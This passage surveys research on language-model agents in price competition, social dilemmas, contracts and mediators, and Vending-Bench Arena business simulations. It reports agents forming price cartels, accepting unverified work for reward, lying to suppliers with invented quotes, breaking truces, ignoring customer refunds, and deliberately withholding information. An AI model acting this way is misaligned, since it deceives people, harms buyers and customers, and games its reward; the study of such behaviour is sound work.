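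How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this with sellers of identical products, a setting where most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost. Agents that chose a new price every period, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. In a second design, which was cheaper to run, the agent read a summary of its own profits every 25 periods and gave a list of probabilities, from which a program drew each price. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

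An agent that reads the raw history can see its rival follow a price rise, and can keep to the higher price. An agent that sees only a summary of its own profits shifts towards lower prices when its rival doesn't follow a rise, because the summary shows only that the higher price earned little. Bichler and colleagues also had one agent of each kind compete in the same market. The agent with the summary updated every period and could not see its rival's prices. The agent with the raw history set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it. From time to time, the higher-priced agent briefly cut its price to win back customers.

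The table compares designs and results, but the results are reported in different measures. For example, in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, a price 22% above the competitive level would be about 72% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

| Study | Sellers | What a seller uses to set its price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Two Q-learners trained together | Both prices from the last period | 85% of the possible profit gain |
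| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Two Q-learners trained apart | Both prices from the last period | 13% of the way to the monopoly price |
| Garra | Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents | 100 periods of history and its own notes | Above the competitive price in 76% or 29% of runs, depending on the instructions |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents | Its own results and the rival's past prices | 22% above the competitive price |
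| Lee | Four agents on one model | 20 periods of history and its own notes | From none to 79% of the possible profit gain, depending on the model |
| Bichler and colleagues | Two language-model agents | A summary of its own profits every 25 periods | Close to the competitive price |

Q-learners have to find a high price by trial and error with one particular partner, and what they learn is of little use with another. Language models have already learned about price wars from their training data, so the outcome depends more on whether the instructions and the history lead them to use it. A test that uses only one setup therefore can't show whether a given model will collude.

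### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asked whether language-model agents stop colluding when the reason for it disappears. Pilot runs with pricing gave no competitive baseline, so the experiment instead had two agents check each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log. The logs were far too long to fit in the agents' messages, so the rule always required rejection, but accepting usually earned the reward. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

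Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models once collusion had formed, then continued each one under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for accepting, with a warning that names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
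| New agent replaces one partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New agent replaces one partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After the reward stopped, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance, but only because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion re-formed more often than it formed between two new agents.

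The agents' weights never changed, so the habit came from in-context learning and stayed in their record of earlier episodes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the reverse for Q-learners, whose high prices vanished with a new partner. Replacing one seller may therefore end high prices among Q-learners but not among agents that learn in context.

A cartel may behave differently from the agents in this game, because those agents could not follow the rule and a summary of the log was often good evidence that the work was sound. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Sellers that have kept prices high face no similar obstacle that a regulator could remove.

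### Collusion without an agreement in competition law

Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so tacit collusion between programs would escape it. In October 2026 Lee still described antitrust law as generally requiring an agreement. Because "collusion" has a legal meaning, Bichler and colleagues avoid using the word for their agents' high prices.

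Anthropic's experiment shows how much can depend on the legal requirement of an agreement. Agents that set minimum prices over a private channel have made an explicit agreement, while agents that only watch a public price list have not, even if buyers end up paying as much. How to assign liability for an explicit agreement that perhaps no person intended is an open question. Evidence that Q-learners do not punish each other makes the legal case harder still. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that programs without a rule for retaliation fit poorly into legal categories built around agreements, though they harm buyers just as much.

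Authorities can also act on the conditions that make coordination easy. The US Department of Justice targeted information sharing in its case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for that approach. Lee points out a different weakness of liability based on conduct. The seller that raises the price may profit least, while the sellers pricing just below it collect most of the gain.

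Garra tested three remedies that need no proof of an agreement. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging sellers for expected damages, which grow with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level. A fixed fine would be less effective in theory, because it costs the same at any collusive price and so gives a cartel no reason to choose a lower one. Adding another active seller had the largest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for that market. The experimenter can calculate the competitive price exactly in a simulation, but a regulator charging for damages would have to estimate it from a market in which the programs may already have raised prices.

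## Language models in social dilemmas, and rules that make cooperation pay, 2023 to 2026

Language models that sell goods can keep prices high together, at the buyers' expense. Researchers have also tested whether models cooperate in ordinary social dilemmas, where cooperating harms nobody outside the group. The results have changed from one generation of models to the next and depend on the goals researchers gave them.

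### From forgiving models to free-riders

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three early models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and they seldom retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. A random opponent doesn't react to the model, so the response r is zero and every act of cooperation lowers the model's reward. A selfish partner could have exploited the two forgiving models. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that even in a repeated game, defecting can be the best policy if the partner always cooperates and the number of rounds is known, so a high cooperation rate isn't proof of good play.

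*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used single-round games to compare models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer with models that do not. In the public goods game, each of four players could put its points into a project that doubled the total and split it equally among them, so a player got back half a point for each point it contributed. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

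| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Models cooperated less with reasoning in every row, but cooperation also varied by developer. DeepSeek's model rarely cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it.

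Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write and work through a series of sub-questions before it chose. With fifteen sub-questions, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial, the last of five sub-questions was an instruction to make sure of its own interest. A step like that specifies what the model should value, so longer thinking may not explain the whole drop.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

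*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. The pool paid out 1.6 times its contents in equal shares. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another afterwards or a group whose members couldn't. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from the recipient.

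If all seven agents join the group with punishments, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4 compared with contributing them. If each of the other six then spends one token on punishing it, the agent loses 18, which is more than it gained. Enforcement therefore takes few tokens from each agent, although each would rather leave it to the others.

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which here means contributing five tokens or fewer. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design had averaged 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time. However, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run,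 with free-riding in 30% of choices, so this is weak evidence of a trend in either direction. To enforce cooperation, every model used rewards more often than punishments, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

In the CoopEval experiments of 2026, recent models defected in single-round dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models wrote. The instructions probably matter as well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but in only about half of those in CoopEval.

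Other recent tests have still found very cooperative models. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told models that their opponent would change from round to round. Several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model with a cooperation rate in the human range of 20 to 50%. Each model either cooperated far more than people or never cooperated.

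*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models in all 276 possible ways and found that similar models cooperated more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a way to use this by showing each agent a single score for how similar its partner is. This is close to Hofstadter's superrationality, since an agent that expects its partner to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate.

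### Unable or unwilling to help

A model can also fail to cooperate because it doesn't foresee the results of its choices. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. If the lake holds at most 100 tonnes and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, too little for the agents to repeat their catch.

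The best model tested in 2024 kept the shared resource going in fewer than 54% of runs, and only the largest models ever managed it. Letting the agents talk to each other helped. So did adding a warning, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes, that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning gave the agents the result of a calculation but didn't change their rewards, so at least some of the failures probably came from poor foresight. These survival rates are two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

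Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate inability to cooperate from unwillingness by removing the social dilemma. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks that each need four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds which piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like without penalty, and an agent keeps its own copy of anything it sends. Only the agent that submits a task earns money for it, but the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always requests, sends and submits without delay completes 204 tasks.

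Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, so any remaining shortfall should come from agents that don't send what others need. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so any shortfall should come from agents that ask for too little or don't submit finished work. The middle three columns of the table give completed tasks as a share of the 204 that the simple program completed.

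| Model | Ordinary runs | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Requests answered in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
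| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

The last column can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that an agent sent without being asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent what others needed but was bad at requesting information and submitting tasks. GPT-5-mini and o3 did almost perfectly when help arrived automatically, but very badly when they only had to send information and submit tasks.

The private notes that o3 wrote before acting suggest that it withheld information on purpose. About 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, and if ten copies of a model all did this, none would send anything.

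The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. Yadav and colleagues count it as unwilling because its output fell to 17% when requests were automatic, but it answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs. Automatic requests go to every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the volume of requests may have caused the drop.

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first told agents the best policy, which was to ask for what they need, send what others ask for, and submit immediately. The second paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information, and the third hid the other agents' earnings. The payment raised o3's output from 34 tasks to about 100. The researchers expected payments to help models that withhold information, and instructions to help models that lack skill. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this well, because it withheld information but its output rose by 99%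 with the instructions and by 75% with the payment. Hiding earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation with general ability, which Yadav and colleagues measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. However, eight models are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation.

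### Training on an agent's own reward

None of these tests changed the models' weights, as a company would by fine-tuning an agent on what it earns. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such training in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, with each agent learning from its own reward. One of their three games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In another, two agents divided items whose values both could see.

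In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message and then claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents get coins in proportion to their claims.

The pair earns most if both tell the truth and all the coins go to the agent with the winning hand. Each then averages 50 a round, since each wins about half the time. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five and averages 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand claims all the coins, it gains 5 and the other agent loses 50.

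Training led every model to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out more cooperative but became greedy during training. In Trust-and-Split, agents reported their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues tried two corrections. The first gave each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. The second was Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method in which an agent returns both help and harm. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen-2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

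| Agent 1's training | Agent 2's training | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| own reward | own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| summed reward | summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| summed reward | own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

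Agents trained on the summed reward do best together but lose badly to a greedy agent, which is trained on its own reward. When the other agents use Advantage Alignment, an owner earns most by using it too, 41.6 compared with 30.0 for greedy training. If the others are greedy, greedy training is slightly better, 27.5 compared with 26.2 for Advantage Alignment. Owners therefore face something like a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other, and greedy training, the cautious choice, avoids only a small loss.

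Piche and colleagues trained new agents against opponents with fixed weights. A Qwen agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning. The Qwen agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model conceded. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because acting greedily earned it less.

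The correction is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a competitor would rarely share.

Rewarding a model for the group's results doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate in new situations either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained it on collective rewards and tested a smaller version in games outside its training. As training progressed, the smaller version's contributions in a public goods game rose to 81% of what it had, fell to 31%, and then recovered only to about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout.

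### Two rules for the item game

Rules can make cooperation pay even for agents that care only about their own reward. Suppose the two agents in the item game sign a contract under which each defector must pay the other agent 1.5. Agent 1's payoff was 1 − p1 + 2·p2. It now also pays 1.5 whenever it defects and receives 1.5 whenever agent 2 does:

V1 = 1 − p1 + 2·p2 − 1.5·(1 − p1) + 1.5·(1 − p2) = 1 + 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p2

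Cooperating now raises agent 1's payoff by 0.5 whatever agent 2 does, so cooperating is its dominant strategy. The contract doesn't change the agents' total payoff, which is still 2 + p1 + p2. If both agents cooperate, neither pays the other and each gets 2.

For a payment t, the formula is V1 = 1 + (t − 1)·p1 + (2 − t)·p2. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. If the payment is above 2, each agent earns more when its partner defects, because it would pay more for the partner's item than the item is worth to it.

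A mediator is a third party that uses a published rule to act for any agent that chooses to delegate to it. In this example, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table gives agent 1's payoffs.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
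| delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Agent 1 earns as much by delegating as by defecting if agent 2 chooses for itself, and 1 more if agent 2 also delegates. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because neither agent gains by delegating alone. Once both agents have signed the contract, by contrast, cooperation is the only equilibrium.

The mediator should not cooperate for an agent that delegates alone, because delegating would then be no safer than cooperating. In the three-player version, where each unit in the pot returns half a unit to everyone, the mediator should contribute only if all three agents delegate. If it contributed for two of them, those two would get 1 each and the third would get 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. Under this rule, one agent that stays out stops the other two from cooperating.

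### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues were the first to compare several such rules with the same agents. They used the item game, the three-player pot, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, which drives both prices down to $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business while its owner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the owner shares, and 4 if neither does.

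The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which entered once with reasoning and once without. They played these games under four kinds of rule:

- Repetition: the same agents keep playing, with a probability of 0.8 that another round follows, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners every round and see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version they also see the records of the agents that partner had met.
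- Mediation: each agent proposes a mediator, all of them vote, and each decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- Contracts: each agent proposes a contract, all of them vote, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do so only if the chance of another round is high enough.

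Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The first two columns are averages over all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last two are average payoffs before selection in two of the games.

| Rule | All models equally common | After simulated selection | Item game (1 to 2) | Three-player pot (1 to 1.5) |
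|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not tested | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.24 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 1.44 |

Repeated play supported cooperation well between two fixed partners but much less well when partners changed. When models could see a partner's reputation, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet, so a good record brought no benefit. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

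Fuller records lowered cooperation. They should have raised it, because a defection may have been a fair punishment, and only the other agent's record can show that. In further tests on the item game, cooperation under reputation rose when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory of retaliation predicts, so the models apparently weren't working out what their reputation was worth.

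Mediation worked less well because weaker models didn't delegate reliably. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable". One such agent can stop the whole group from cooperating in the three-player pot, which helps explain why contracts did so much better there.

Contracts also let some agents earn more than they would have under full cooperation. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the common scale, because a cooperator can collect payments from partners that defect. Claude averaged 0.85 in the three-player pot, less than the 1 it would have earned if everybody had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

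The agents wrote most of these rules well. In the three-player pot, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case, and in the item game 81% did. In the trust game, which was harder, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%. The group used only the proposal that won the vote, so one good proposal was often enough.

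Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, the models that earned higher payoffs became more common, as if users were switching to them. Without a rule, GPT-4o disappeared because it cooperated too often, and average payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that handled the rule badly became rare, and almost all of the population cooperated.

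This is encouraging, because competition between self-interested users made cooperation more common. But selection was limited to six existing models, none of which had been trained to find weaknesses in a contract or mediator. Piche and colleagues' Qwen agent learned to exploit a much larger model after only about 50 training steps, so agents trained against a particular mediator might produce considerably worse outcomes for the group than the six in CoopEval.

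### What contracts and mediators need

A contract depends on somebody observing what the agents did. Suppose a defector in the item game has to pay 1.5 only if somebody detects the defection, which happens with probability d. Cooperating then changes an agent's payoff by −1 + 1.5d, so the contract works only if d is above 2/3. Doubling the payment to 3 lowers the required d to 1/3. But the payment goes to the other agent, which can gain by falsely reporting a defection, and a larger payment increases that gain. Somebody other than the two agents therefore has to check whether a defection happened.

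*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarises experiments by Gallego in which agents received several measures of how well the group was doing. The agents cooperated more, but Gallego also identified ways they could exploit the definitions of those measures without making the group better off.

Whoever enforces a contract must know its terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) proposes a shared record that every agent can see and sign, and tests versions ranging from formal terms to ordinary language. The enforcer must also be able to collect. An agent with nothing to forfeit can sign any contract without risk, so either its owner must be liable or the agent must deposit the 1.5 in advance. The payoff must also be something agents can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that is worth more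 to its owner, who is attached to it, than to anybody else.

A mediator avoids the problem of detection by acting on the agents' behalf. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which simulated a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly punishments or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. But a mediator needs control over the agents' actions. If agent 2 can delegate and then take its item back, agent 1 is no better protected than it would be without a mediator.

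The agents also have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. Suppose both agents in the item game delegate, but with probability e the mediator secretly favours agent 2, giving it agent 1's item and letting it keep its own. Agent 1's average payoff is then 2·(1 − e), so delegating beats defecting only if e is below 1/2.

These services are free in CoopEval. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such comparisons mostly ignore the cost of the rules themselves. In the item game, each agent gains 1 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so a mediator that charged each agent more than 1 would leave them worse off than mutual defection.

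Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same rules can support collusion against outsiders. In their traveller's dilemma, for example, full cooperation means that both sellers charge $5 instead of $2, and the buyers, who are not players in the game, have no vote on the contract.

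## Agents with rival goals in open-ended work, 2026

In the CoopEval games, an agent chose among a few actions under fixed rules. An agent that runs a shop or maintains a program has many more ways to affect others. It can write to its competitors, make them promises, trade with them or get in their way. In 2026 several teams gave language-model agents this kind of freedom and conflicting goals.

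### Competing vending machines

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses. In its main test, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the test ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change an attractive offer later, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The agent is instructed to maximise its profits and is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

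In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each agent's score is its own final balance. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so an agent that charges a little more than its rivals can lose nearly all its sales. In games from July 2026, the agents knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site.

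The instructions varied between rounds. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took part, they included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about that model. In the July games, the agents' mission was to make more money than the other models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

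A cartel that earns every seller another $1,000 benefits an agent that only wants a high balance, but not one that only wants to finish ahead of the others, because all the balances rise by the same amount. An agent that wants to finish first does better by persuading its rivals to charge more and then undercutting them. A contest for first place is zero-sum between two agents, though with three, two can still combine against the third. Some of the behaviour in the Arena may therefore be due more to the agents' instructions than to the models.

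### Cartels and broken truces

Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena in early 2026, as Futurism reported. It recruited all three of its competitors, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month and used no other supplier. This was false, as it had bought from the supplier's competitors, but the claim got it a 40% discount.

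Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, and could then dictate the competitor's prices without relying on the competitor to keep a promise. Lukas Petersson, who runs the company behind the tests, described this in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. He also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved well and won its round simply by offering lower prices.

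Three models competed in each of three later rounds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the June results, and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the September results. The July balances come from TechFeed.

| Round | Models | Games | Average final balances | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Fable 5 finished last | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
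| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | 6 | about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | 4 | $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 | None |

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models from the June round in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but it also tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its emails. In one run it described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

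GPT-5.6 Sol used a cartel differently in the July round. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

If customers always choose the cheapest machine, undercutting almost triples an agent's profit until the others respond. At $2.15, each agent sells a third of the bottles at a margin of $0.65, or about $0.22 for every bottle the group sells. At $2.14, the undercutter sells all of them at a margin of $0.64. If the others responded by selling at cost forever, the grim trigger formula would give a patience threshold of (0.64 − 0.22)/0.64, or about 0.66, which corresponds to an interaction expected to last about three rounds. The agents had up to a year of trading ahead of them, so impatience seems a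 poor explanation for the betrayal. An instruction to beat the other models explains it better, as does the chance that rivals would retaliate only mildly.

TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The truces were not binding. Agents could report each other to the simulated management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. CoopEval's contracts worked because the experimenters enforced them, while an Arena agent that kept its word had no protection against one that didn't.

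### Invented prices and unpaid refunds

Agents did not collude in the September games, but all three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This excludes mistakes about prices, which models often make.

In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false quote, which saved the agent 26% on each soda. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

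These lies worked because suppliers treated a quoted price as information about the market. If most buyers invented quotes, a sensible supplier would stop believing them, just as the firm in the hiring game learns nothing from a degree once everybody studies. Honest buyers would then lose a useful way to negotiate. The simulation can't show this longer-term damage because an agent's lies in one run don't affect the next.

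Customers lost out more directly. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over its six July games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, according to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. If both agents received similar complaints, paying fewer refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, but it still finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol on average.

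It is not clear that collusion increased profits. Fable 5 started the cartels in June and finished last. The three agents in September, none of which colluded, earned about 50% more in total than the three in July. The models differed, so this comparison can't show that cartels lowered profits, but it gives no reason to think an agent has to collude to do well in the Arena.

### A change in training between two Claude models

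Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, provides something close to a natural experiment on the causes of this misconduct. Anthropic had trained its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Opus 4.8, says that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

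Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model showed no sign of the deception and power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models, such as lying about refunds or using supplies to control a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it agreed on prices with its competitors and raised its own main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed amount. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty in the simulation, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons. An agent that refrains from misconduct only to avoid a penalty may behave worse where it expects none.

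Earnings also fell. The table shows final balances in the solo test at two settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and that in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also reports that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If a drink sells for $2.15, paying $1.50 for it instead of $0.75 cuts the margin by more than half.

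The difference between the two settings suggests that the missing training explains only part of the drop. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High, so it filled its context window more often and had to replace its history with a shorter summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it did worse because it lost more of that history. The 27% gap at High may therefore be a better guide to the effect of the training than the 73% gap at Max, but even the 27% gap may partly reflect other differences between the models.

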